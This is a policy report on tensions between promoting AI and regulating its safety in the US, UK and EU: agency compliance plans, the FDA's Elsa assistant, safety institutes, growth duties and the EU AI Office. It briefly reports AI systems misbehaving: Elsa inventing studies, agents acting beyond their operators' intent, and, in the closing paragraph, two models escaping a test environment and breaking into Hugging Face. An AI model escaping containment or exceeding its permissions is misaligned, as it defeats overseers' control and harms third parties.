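*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, found that 30 of the 35 largest agencies had published either a plan for complying with M-24-10 or a statement that they did not use AI. But 89% of publicly named Chief AI Officers also held another senior post, often as chief information officer. Of the 42 agencies that filed plans, 14 said they were setting up safeguards for generative AI, and only nine explained how these worked. The team collected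 its data in October 2024, before M-24-10's deadline for safeguards, so it could not test whether agencies would have stopped using unsafe tools.

Both memos required agencies to publish compliance plans within 180 days, which allows a rough comparison between the two policies. In 2024, 19 of the 24 largest agencies published theirs on time and the other five followed within weeks. In 2025, reporters could find plans from only about 13 of the 24, according to figures in FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). When FedScoop asked, NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown. The shutdown began on 1 October, the day after the plans were due, so it could have prolonged the delays but does not explain why agencies missed the deadline.

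The shutdowns explain other delays better. The first lasted 43 days and led OMB to move the deadline for publishing inventories from early December 2025 to 28 January 2026, which left less time between the first inventories and the safeguards deadline. A later shutdown had affected Homeland Security for more than 50 days when FedScoop made its enquiry. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected this excuse because the department had known about the deadline for a year.

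Staff cuts probably did more lasting damage. Langevin notes that 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025. The Biden administration had brought in at least 200 AI specialists, many of them still on probation and therefore easy to dismiss. Agencies also lost whole digital teams, including Homeland Security's AI Corps. An agency can order software in a week, but it needs trained people to test it and work out whom it could harm. Yet Veterans Affairs, which planned to shed nearly 30,000 staff in 2025, completed its fields, while some small agencies with few tools did not. How much managers cared about the deadline may also have mattered.

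Agencies' use of generative AI was also growing quickly before any order to speed it up. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 32 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024, so safeguards might have fallen behind under any president.

The order itself seems to have had a smaller effect, mainly on which tools needed safeguards. Brookings found that agencies had downgraded 32 of 207 uses, or 15%. The narrower test probably explains only some of these downgrades, since agencies did not always give it as the reason. The 15% figure also covers only the tools that Brookings could match, and it dates from before the deadline, when agencies had the most to gain from removing the label.

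It is hard to separate the effects of the order from those of the cuts because the same administration was responsible for both, and it presented AI partly as a way to manage with fewer people. Some agencies would have missed the deadline in any case. But the order gave struggling agencies an easier option than fixing or withdrawing a tool, and the cuts gave them more reason to take it. Nobody seems to have compared agencies that lost many technical staff with similar agencies that lost few, which would show how much the cuts mattered.

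Adoption is also much easier to count than safety, as Biber's argument predicts. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. No comparable figure exists for how often those employees caught the chatbot's mistakes.

### The Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, one of the five that had not updated their inventories. The FDA decides whether AI-enabled medical devices can be sold and judges the evidence in drug applications, some of which now comes from AI. In January 2025 it proposed that drug companies should show that an AI model is credible for the specific question they use it to answer.

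Four months later its commissioner, Marty Makary, gave every FDA centre until the end of June to start using generative AI in its own work. The agency launched an assistant called Elsa on 2 June. Elsa summarises reports of side effects, compares product labels and helps staff review study protocols. The FDA published no assessment of Elsa like the one it was asking companies to make of their own models. In July, CNN reported that some employees had found Elsa inventing studies and misrepresenting research. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that it could make things up, like other language models, and Makary pointed out that staff did not have to use it.

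By December 2025 the FDA reported that more than 70% of its staff had used Elsa, and it began offering them AI agents that can carry out multi-step tasks. High voluntary use is some evidence that staff find the assistant helpful but, as with Magic Notes, not that their work has become more accurate. The department had cut about 3,500 FDA jobs in April 2025, so the remaining reviewers may need the assistant more and have less time to check its output. No public evidence shows that Elsa has led the FDA to approve an unsafe drug.

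In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its rules for some of the AI it regulates. Its revised guidance lets companies sell, without FDA review, more kinds of software that advises doctors, as long as a doctor can independently examine the reasons for the advice. This resembles the personnel office's reasoning about hiring and has the same weakness, since wrong advice can mislead even a doctor who is able to check it, as in the trial in Pakistan. The exemption dates from a 2016 law, however, and the revision fits the administration's general policy of deregulation, so there is little reason to attribute it to the agency's enthusiasm for its own assistant.

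### The Commerce Department's AI safety institute

The Commerce Department, which had also not updated its inventory, exists largely to help American business. In 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute there, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. The institute was never a regulator, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it early access to their models. It and its British counterpart published test results on one model from each company.

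On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security" and that standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would still make voluntary testing agreements with companies and look for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. Britain had renamed its own body the AI Security Institute a few months earlier.

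Safety testing continued. In September 2025 the centre described how it and the British institute had found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. They needed close cooperation with the company to find the flaws, and a more distant or hostile body might not have had it.

However, the first full model evaluations the centre published under its new name were of Chinese systems. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable than American ones and much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The department was also preparing a programme, which the president had ordered in July, to promote exports of American AI.

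The findings about DeepSeek may well be right, since the centre published its methods and other researchers had also found the company's models easy to manipulate. But a foreign government choosing between American and Chinese models would have reason to discount the findings, much as Americans in 1971 discounted what the AEC told them about radiation. The centre could reduce that doubt by publishing equally detailed tests of American models, including unflattering results. Companies give it access voluntarily, though, and it works for a department that wants to sell their products.

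## The United Kingdom: safety regulators asked to report on AI growth

British ministers have gone further than OMB by asking regulators to promote AI. In January 2026 they asked 19 regulators, which together oversee railways, medicines, banks and personal data, to help firms adopt AI and to report each year on the resulting growth. These regulators have not become promoters in the way the AEC was, because they still have duties to protect people. But ministers did not ask them for a matching report on harm.

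### From the Growth Duty to the AI plan

The Growth Duty, in force since 2017, requires specified regulators to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth. In particular, they must consider acting only when needed and keeping any action proportionate. "Have regard" is weak wording because a regulator must think about growth but may decide that something else matters more. Ministers have said in guidance that the duty does not automatically outrank a regulator's other duties. The FAA's 1958 mandate, which listed the development of aviation alongside its safety, was much stronger. In 2024 ministers extended the Growth Duty to the regulators of energy, water and communications.

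The government commissioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a national plan for AI. *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) advised departments to tell their regulators to focus on safe AI innovation. It also advised departments to work with regulators on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed or adapted rules. Recommendation 28 was that every regulator should publish a yearly report on how it had enabled innovation and growth driven by AI, including how long it took to issue guidance and decide on licences, and what resources it gave to AI work.

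Clifford also considered safety. He wanted the government to pay for regulators to learn more about AI, to fund tools that check whether AI systems work as claimed, and to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. A regulator that understands AI can approve a good product faster and is more likely to spot a bad one. He argued for regulation on the grounds that clear rules give firms the confidence to invest.

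However, he doubted that regulators would ever have enough reason to promote innovation on the scale the government wanted. If they did not, he suggested, ministers could empower a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". It might issue licences for AI trials that override the sector regulator's rules, and would take on liability for the risks. Having to pay for accidents would give the body some reason to be careful, but the money would come from taxpayers, and the officials who granted a licence might have moved on before anyone claimed compensation.

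### The letter of January 2026

The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the business secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to regulators on 28 January 2026 rather than create the central body at that point. *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026), the template for the letters, starts from the premise that adoption of AI depends on "citizens' confidence in its safety". The ministers asked each regulator to publish a plan by May covering matters such as guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes that can handle products that change after approval, access to anonymised or synthetic data, and sandboxes where these would help.

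The regulators must then report every year on how their approach "has enabled innovation and growth driven by AI". Kendall and Kyle wanted the reports to include transparent metrics, lessons learned and any changes needed to remove barriers to adoption. They used the word "safe" throughout their letter but did not ask for the number of accidents, complaints or withdrawn products. Regulators could include these figures, since the letter leaves the choice of metrics open.

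Suppose a regulator reviews 200 AI products a year, of which 20 are dangerous. A full review takes six months and catches 18 of the 20, while a faster one takes three months and catches 14. If the regulator switches to the faster review, its report on AI growth will show that it halved the waiting time. The report will not show that six dangerous products reached the public instead of two, unless somebody looks for them.

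The faster review might still be the right choice. It gets 180 sound products to the public three months earlier, a gain of 540 product-months, but it also lets through four more dangerous ones. It is therefore better overall if each dangerous product does less harm than a sound one does good in 135 months. That may be true of software that sorts invoices, but it is hard to believe of software that reads scans for tumours. A minister who sees only the waiting times can't tell whether the faster review does more good than harm.

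### Rail, personal data and communications

The list in DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) includes the Office of Rail and Road and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. It leaves out Ofcom, the communications regulator, so Ofcom's published approach to AI is not a reply to Kendall and Kyle's letter. The departments also changed the letter slightly for each recipient. The three regulators differ considerably in what they could report alongside a growth figure.

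The rail regulator already inspects the railway for safety and oversees the finances of the company that runs the tracks. It has published yearly figures on deaths and injuries for many years. These could easily be set next to any figure on AI, but readers would learn little about AI from the comparison, because serious train accidents are rare in Britain and the yearly totals do not separate accidents in which software played a part. To learn whether an AI system for inspecting track was safe, the regulator would need to know how many faults the system missed and how many the people it replaced had missed.

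The Information Commissioner's Office had made its main promises about AI before the letter. In June 2025 it promised to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and to look closely at recruitment software and police facial recognition. An Act passed that year made protecting personal data its main objective, along with promoting "public trust and confidence" in how organisations use it. O'Neill would presumably object to the aim of promoting trust, because a regulator can only supply evidence. The Act also required the office to consider innovation and competition.

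One growth measure the office already has is the use of an online tool that writes privacy notices for small firms. About 6,000 businesses had used it by the time of an audit in January 2026. Like the FDA's figure for Elsa, this measure counts users. It does not show whether the notices are accurate. But the tool helps firms obey the law as well as save money, so growth and protection need not conflict.

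Ofcom set out its approach to AI in mid-2025. Most of its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so firms can generally adopt AI without asking it first. Ofcom also enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires websites to deal with illegal content, including content made by AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X after people used X's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. The Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation in early February, within days of the letter. The letter evidently did not stop either regulator from investigating a prominent AI company, although a scandal of that size would have been hard to ignore.

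### What the auditors found

A week before the letter, the National Audit Office reported in *Regulating for growth* (2026) on how regulators had responded to earlier requests of this kind. It surveyed regulators subject to the Growth Duty and received 56 replies. About 40 of them (71%) said they had taken specific steps because of the duty. Some had changed their impact assessments to take account of growth, or given growth more weight in decisions.

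The auditors did not check what the regulators had done, and regulators have a reason to tell the government's auditor that they are carrying out their legal duties, so the true share could be lower than 71%. The number of regulators that have the duty is also uncertain, because the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), which was responsible for the duty, had no definitive list. When DBT asked for voluntary reports in 2024, only 18 regulators replied.

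Nobody knows whether the duty has made the economy grow, because DBT and the Treasury do not have the data. Nearly half of the regulators that replied to the survey did not know how their own department defined growth. This weakens the case for the duty, but it also slightly eases the usual fear that a regulator with two mandates will sacrifice safety for growth, since that is harder to do when the goal is unclear. Since 2005, governments have started at least ten programmes to cut the cost of regulation, without formally evaluating why some of the earlier ones had worked better than others.

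The auditors' most important finding for safety was that the Treasury and DBT did not ask departments to state how much risk they would accept, even though a March 2025 Treasury plan was meant, among other things, to make regulators less averse to risk. The auditors gave mortgages as an example. If a regulator relaxes the rules on who can borrow, more people will buy homes and more will lose them, and somebody has to decide how many repossessions are tolerable. Without a stated limit, ministers may urge a regulator to take more risk and then blame it when a product it approved turns out to be unsafe.

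Without a limit, promotion is also hard to oversee. Members of parliament could debate a minister's instruction that a regulator accept up to a certain number of faulty devices in exchange for faster approvals, but "be less risk-averse" contains no number to debate. However, ministers have a political reason to avoid naming an acceptable number of injuries, and regulators may prefer not to ask. In June 2026 the Commons Public Accounts Committee also concluded that the two departments lacked a "robust plan" for cutting the cost of regulation, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

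### Counting the cost of paperwork

The March 2025 plan sets one firm numerical target, which is to cut the administrative burden of regulation by 25% by the end of this parliament, or £5.6 billion a year out of an estimated £22.4 billion. The administrative burden is what firms spend on demonstrating and reporting that they comply, not what they spend on being safe. For a landlord, it includes the price of an energy certificate but not of insulation.

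Some of the most useful safety rules for AI, such as a duty to report incidents or to give a regulator test results before a product goes on sale, add to the administrative burden. The cost counts against the target unless ministers make an exception, as they did for building safety, and the accidents the rules prevent do not offset it.

The size of this effect depends on whom a rule covers. If 100 AI developers each had to spend £200,000 a year on reports, the total would be £20 million, less than 0.4% of the target. If 50,000 firms that use AI each had to spend £4,000, the total would be £200 million, or about 3.6%. The target therefore gives ministers little reason to resist rules for the companies that build the most advanced models, but more reason to resist rules for the employers, landlords and clinics that use AI on the public. Cases like Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal arise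 from this kind of use.

In *Taming Leviathan* (2026), John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former minister, argue that governments' incentives mostly favour more regulation. Governments are under constant pressure to regulate, they argue, while the costs fall on businesses and consumers and do not appear in any department's budget. They cite a survey in which the smallest firms spent around 18 times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. They want the government to count the full cost of rules, not just the paperwork, and at least stop the total from rising.

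This is the reverse of Biber's argument, because a firm that never started is as hard to see as an accident that never happened. Neither argument shows which loss is bigger, and the answer probably differs by sector. Voters demand rules after a train crash, but hardly anybody notices when a recruitment tool rejects good candidates, so the pressure to regulate recruitment may be weak even if regulation in general is excessive.

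The government seems persuaded by their general diagnosis. In November 2026, a month after Kingman and Vadera recommended doing so, it restored the Better Regulation Executive, a central unit for cutting the cost of rules. Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) reports that the unit's chair, William Sargent, will oversee progress towards the 25% target.

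### The AI Growth Lab and the Regulating for Growth Bill

In October 2025, DSIT consulted on a milder version of Clifford's idea of a body that could set rules aside. The proposed AI Growth Lab would be a set of sandboxes in which firms could test AI products while the government switched off or adapted particular rules for a limited time. Kendall named healthcare, transport, professional services and advanced manufacturing as likely places to start. A firm would need a licence, and officials could stop a trial that became too risky and fine a firm that broke the terms. DSIT asked whether central government or the existing regulators should run the scheme.

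DSIT also proposed red lines, which are protections that no trial could relax, such as those for consumers, safety, fundamental rights, workers and intellectual property. The red lines and the licences are the government's answer to fears that a sandbox will become a way around the law. How much reassurance they offer depends largely on what counts as a safety rule. A requirement that a doctor sign off each scan result might be a safety rule, or it might be the kind of outdated procedure that the lab exists to test. Under the central version, the decision would fall to a government that wants the trial to go ahead.

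However, if trials could not involve any rule that affects safety, the lab could do little in medicine or transport, where nearly every rule does. A well-run trial can also improve safety by showing that a new method catches more errors than the one the rule requires. The value of such trials as evidence depends on the government publishing the failures as well as the successes, which a fair test of Magic Notes would also require.

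The planned Regulating for Growth Bill combines sandbox powers with ministerial steers, which are statements of what ministers expect a regulator to put first. Departments already send steers where the law allows. A steer can shift the balance between growth and protection without changing the regulator's duties, and issuing one is easier than passing a law. But it is at least a written instruction from a named minister. If the minister used it to state how much risk the government would accept, it would fill the gap the auditors found and fit the division of labour Hanson wanted at the NRC.

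The plans have continued under Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026. That September his chancellor, John Healey, promised powers that would help businesses test and scale up technologies "from delivery robots to medical treatments" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026).

### The AI Security Institute

The British government does its most technical AI safety work in a body that cannot make rules. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test the most advanced models. It became part of DSIT, which was also in charge of promoting AI. In February 2025 Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

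On the same day, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI could improve public services. A similar agreement with OpenAI followed in July 2025, covering investment in Britain and government use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI also agreed in it to share more technical information with the institute. A government that wants a company's investment, products and technical information has good reason to stay on good terms with the company. That probably makes it easier for the institute to get access, but harder for it to publish unflattering results.

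The institute's access to models depends on the companies' goodwill. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told parliament that the government had been working with the companies and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, added that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He called the institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, the world's leading one of its kind. But the need to negotiate for access it already had suggests that the companies could have withdrawn it.

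Ministers value the institute partly because it serves growth. Clifford described its early tests as a source of international influence and wanted any new law on advanced models to preserve its good relations with the companies. He also cited it as a model for attracting talent to Britain. This conflict is milder than the one at the MMS, because the institute collects no royalties and needs a reputation for tests that catch dangers in order to attract talent and influence.

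Ministers discuss AI's faults in public, though often alongside its promise. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September statement to parliament, Narayan (2026) opened with economic growth and scientific breakthroughs, then reported that AI agents had repeatedly acted beyond what their operators intended over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had all reported such incidents. He also cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

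### The committee's case for a separate regulator

In October 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the business department, opened an inquiry into AI safety. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned the institute and senior officials.

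The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first findings on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute but points out that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company does not. The committee therefore wants a regulator with legal powers, separate from the institute.

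The committee listed ten gaps in British law and policy. The government has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable, a complaint the auditors also made about growth. It cannot compel access to models, have safety claims independently verified, or stop a company from releasing a model. The committee also found weak controls on how companies use models internally, no required evidence of safety before release, no compulsory incident reporting, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. People who suffer harm have poor redress, and whistleblowers have poor protection.

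The members presented their ten proposals as a way to get more AI into use, as their title suggests. They argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, that recent incidents had damaged that trust, and that Britain could earn money by exporting its skill in testing. A regulator might also win trust just by looking strict, but most of the proposals would make AI systems or their developers more trustworthy even if public trust fell, as it might when companies have to report incidents.

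If the regulator were separate from the institute, the institute's scientists could go on working closely with companies, much as accident investigators do with airlines, while somebody else decided on penalties. The drawback is the one that worried the Joint Committee's staff when they considered splitting the AEC. Few people can evaluate an advanced model, and most of them work for the companies or the institute. A regulator without its own experts would depend on the institute's findings, and companies might become less open with the institute if what they showed it could lead to a fine. If the institute withheld that information from the regulator, the regulator would know too little to do its job.

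Another difficulty is that, as the committee acknowledged, American and Chinese firms develop most of the strongest models, largely outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a company might respond by not selling it there. That would harm British users more than the company, so the threat of a ban is only moderately strong. This may be why the committee also wants an international convention.

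The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, concludes that the government has focused on the growth benefits of AI, although it has taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security. The committee was concerned with everyday uses, such as software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for disciplinary action. It found that many regulators deal with some of the harm but no single body coordinates them. A regulator for advanced models might not close that gap, since the software that harms a prisoner may be quite simple.

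### The government's answer

In September, before the committee reported, Narayan (2026) wrote to its chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham went further on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him at a hearing of committee chairs.

The institute's directors had just warned Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed their uncertainty (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister read two passages aloud and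 told the chairs that some people in the companies were themselves worried by the pace.

He then proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. And AI should be a force for good that stays out of the hands of bad actors.

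Byrne noted that the principles echo many of his committee's. Two of the ten gaps, on incident reports and independent checks, match Burnham's principles directly. The gap on the power to stop a release matches only loosely, because Burnham did not specify who would intervene or under what law. None of the four principles covers redress or protection for whistleblowers. The bigger difference is that the committee wants British legislation, whereas Burnham was starting a negotiation. In the meantime, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

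The Budget also added £500 million for several purposes, including testing advanced AI and defending public services against cyberattacks, according to the same announcement. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before parliament, will require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This adds to the administrative burden the government has promised to cut, so the target has not stopped ministers from supporting a safety rule they think is urgent.

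### Who now promotes and who tests

The government's reorganisation has moved the jobs of promoting AI and overseeing its safety, but has not clearly separated them. In September 2026 Narayan held his post in both the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, whose name suggests that it combines the work of DSIT and DBT. The page on which de Zoete and Burnikell published their letter still described the institute as part of DSIT. This makes it hard for the public to find out which minister controls the institute's budget.

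The prime minister oversees both the promotion of AI and its safety. An AI Taskforce led by Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports to him on the growth AI could bring and the risks it poses. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee tasked with unlocking the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely". This arrangement brings safety concerns into the biggest decisions, which a remote regulator might be unable to do. It also means that only parliament and the courts can overrule the government from outside. The institute's directors could warn the prime minister bluntly, and he chose to publish the warning. A law entitling them to publish such warnings themselves would protect them under a prime minister who chose not to.

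Personal ties to AI companies may affect public trust as much as the way government is organised. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford wrote the government's AI plan well before this appointment, and the job is not evidence that he favoured Anthropic in it. But people who learn that the plan's author now lobbies for an AI company have a reason to discount its claims, including the sound ones.

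### Has growth pressure changed a safety decision?

The clearest examples of regulators changing course concern money. The energy regulator, Ofgem, told the auditors that the Growth Duty had contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in the electricity grid. When ministers asked for ideas on growth, the Financial Conduct Authority offered in January 2025 to simplify mortgage rules and to discuss how many defaults would be acceptable in exchange for easier lending. That March, it reminded lenders that they could apply its affordability tests flexibly. The regulator accepted more risk to the public in response to a request for growth, although many borrowers may well be better off. It also openly raised the question of how much harm is acceptable, which ministers had not done.

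Ministers have also shown regulators that they expect a stronger focus on growth. In January 2025 they replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the competition regulator, with a former head of Amazon's British business for that reason. His post concerned competition rather than safety, but the heads of other regulators will have noticed why he was replaced.

For AI itself, the best evidence comes from changes to the law. The government promoted its 2025 data legislation as worth £10 billion to the economy. The resulting Act lets organisations make more of their important decisions by machine alone, as long as they tell the people affected and let them contest the result and ask for a human review. As the Dutch caseworkers' experience shows, such a review protects people only if the reviewer can find out what went wrong. Ministers gave growth as a reason for the change, so the link is fairly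 direct, though they also wanted to simplify rules that many firms found confusing.

Britain's lack of a law on advanced AI is a less certain case. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a bill, partly for fear of making Britain less attractive to AI companies and partly to stay close to the Trump administration. The committee found in November 2026 that Britain still had no legislative framework for such models. The push for growth was probably one reason, but diplomacy, a crowded timetable and uncertainty about what to require could each have delayed a bill.

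In most of these cases ministers or parliament made the decision, and the regulators followed. Similarly, the pressure on the MMS for quick permits came from Congress. This suggests that moving the institute or rewriting a regulator's duties would leave the strongest source of pressure in place. Decisions inside a regulator are harder to observe, because a quietly dropped inspection leaves little trace. Researchers could look for such decisions by comparing inspections and enforcement at Ofcom, Ofgem and the water regulator, Ofwat, before and after the Growth Duty applied to them in 2024, and comparing any changes with those at regulators whose duties stayed the same. Three regulators make a small sample, and Ofcom was taking on its online safety work at about the same time.

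## The European Union: one Commission that promotes AI and enforces the AI Act

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), can test advanced AI models and give orders to the companies that build them. Britain's AI Security Institute can test models but cannot give such orders. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and to order a model off the market. It also has a strategy to get European firms and public services to use more AI, and one office inside the Commission works on both enforcement and this strategy.

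### The aims of the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and decisions about benefits. Under *Article 1*, the Act aims both to improve the EU's internal market and increase the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and to ensure a high level of protection for people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

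Read literally, the article's mandate is more careful than those of the older American agencies, because officials are to promote trustworthy AI, and somebody must first establish that a system is trustworthy. The article does not ask them to raise public trust, an aim O'Neill thought stupid. But the EU's statistics office counts firms that use any kind of AI. Nobody can yet count the firms that use trustworthy AI, because the main rules for deciding which systems qualify do not apply until December 2027.

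### From rules to trust to adoption

In a 2020 white paper, the Commission called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of digital technology. It expected one law to serve both aims because rules would make AI systems more trustworthy, which would lead people to trust them and so to use them. In *Governing AI Decision-Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) describe this approach as treating AI policy as a response to a "trust deficit", whereas American governments have worried about an "innovation gap".

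Rules improve systems only if somebody checks that developers follow them. Most developers of high-risk systems will assess their own products, sign a declaration that they conform to the Act and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. Outside inspectors will mainly check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an inspection, such as lifts. If developers sell 100 high-risk systems, of which 80 meet the requirements, and attach the mark to all 100, buyers cannot use it to tell which systems comply. If inspectors then force 15 of the 20 bad systems off the market, 80 of the remaining 85 comply, or 94%, and the mark becomes useful only because of the inspections.

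Better AI systems will not necessarily earn more trust. Most people in British surveys say laws would make them more comfortable with AI, but in experiments certification seals have generally raised trust only among people who already trusted the issuer. Bareis (2024) points out in *The trustification of AI* that the EU's rules never define trust and rely on the declaration of conformity as the main sign of trustworthiness. Bareis finds this slightly circular, since it comes close to calling AI regulation trustworthy because the EU does the regulating.

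The CE mark might also distract people from what they should be judging, a worry that *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) calls "displaced trust". For example, a job applicant who sees that an employer's ranking tool has the mark may stop asking how the employer uses it, even though the mark does not show how often the tool is wrong or whether managers ever read the files it ranks low. The paper also notes that the Act has no explicit goal for people's trust in each other or in institutions.

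Relying on a mark can be reasonable, since few people could test an AI system themselves. The objection is strongest when the checks behind the mark are weak, because people's trust in it is then unearned. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions about them, which directs their attention back to the particular case.

The link from trust to adoption looks weakest. The share of EU firms with ten or more employees that use AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, before any of the high-risk rules applied. Trust was evidently not a prerequisite for those firms. Employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues relied on AI they said they did not trust, and people who claim benefits cannot choose whether an agency uses AI on them. Rules could still increase adoption among hospitals or banks, which may hold back because they don't know what the law allows.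 Legal clarity would cause that increase, and it could happen without any change in public trust.

Safety rules are less secure when officials defend them on the grounds that they increase adoption, because any evidence that the rules slow adoption becomes a reason to relax them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, still defended regulation this way in the autumn of 2026. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, she argued that it builds the trust on which innovation depends.

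### The AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024 as part of its department for digital policy, not as a separate agency. Under the legal definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, the office is a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to it in the Act means the Commission.

The Act makes the Commission the sole enforcer of the rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model and order its developer to reduce a risk. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

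The office's promotional work includes helping to carry out the Apply AI strategy, which the Commission launched on 8 October 2025. The strategy aims to put about €1 billion into the use of AI in sectors such as health care, manufacturing and public services. It encourages organisations to take an "AI first" approach, considering AI as a possible solution whenever they make a strategic decision, while weighing its risks. This advice is milder than the American adoption mandate because organisations are free to ignore it.

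Some of the office's tasks serve both purposes:

| Task | Type |
|---|---|
| Testing general-purpose models, demanding documents and fining developers | Enforcement |
| Handling complaints and whistleblowers' reports | Enforcement |
| Helping to carry out the Apply AI strategy, including its forum, the Apply AI Alliance | Promotion |
| Supporting European AI research and start-ups | Promotion |
| Explaining the law to firms, with the AI Act Service Desk | Both |
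| Running an EU-wide regulatory sandbox, if it sets one up | Both |

The service desk is a help line that opened on the same day as the strategy. *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (European Commission, 2025) presents it as a source of the legal certainty that firms need to "scale up trustworthy AI". Such advice can improve compliance as well as adoption.

The two jobs come closest together in the office's regulatory sandbox. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and allows the office to run a sandbox for the systems it supervises. The purposes of a sandbox include "facilitating and accelerating" access to the EU market. The office's staff could therefore help a firm launch a chatbot and later have to decide whether to fine the firm over it. They would also know the product unusually well by then,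 which is Carrigan's argument for keeping such jobs together.

Little in the law separates enforcement from promotion. When the Commission organised the AI Office in 2024, it put regulation and AI safety in different units from innovation and robotics, but under the same director. The office does not have a financial stake in AI like the one the MMS had in oil. A scientific panel of experts independent of AI developers can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. The panel cannot order a recall, but an alert would make it harder for officials to say they had not known about the danger.

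Promoting AI might make the office either stricter or more lenient. American companies develop most of the strongest models, so an official who wanted to help European developers might be stricter with American ones. The same official might be lenient with the Americans because European firms depend on their models, or to avoid a trade dispute with Washington. Critics can therefore suspect a political motive behind either a fine or a decision not to impose one.

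### The first months of enforcement

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Chinese article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. He wanted the EU's AI Office to be more active.

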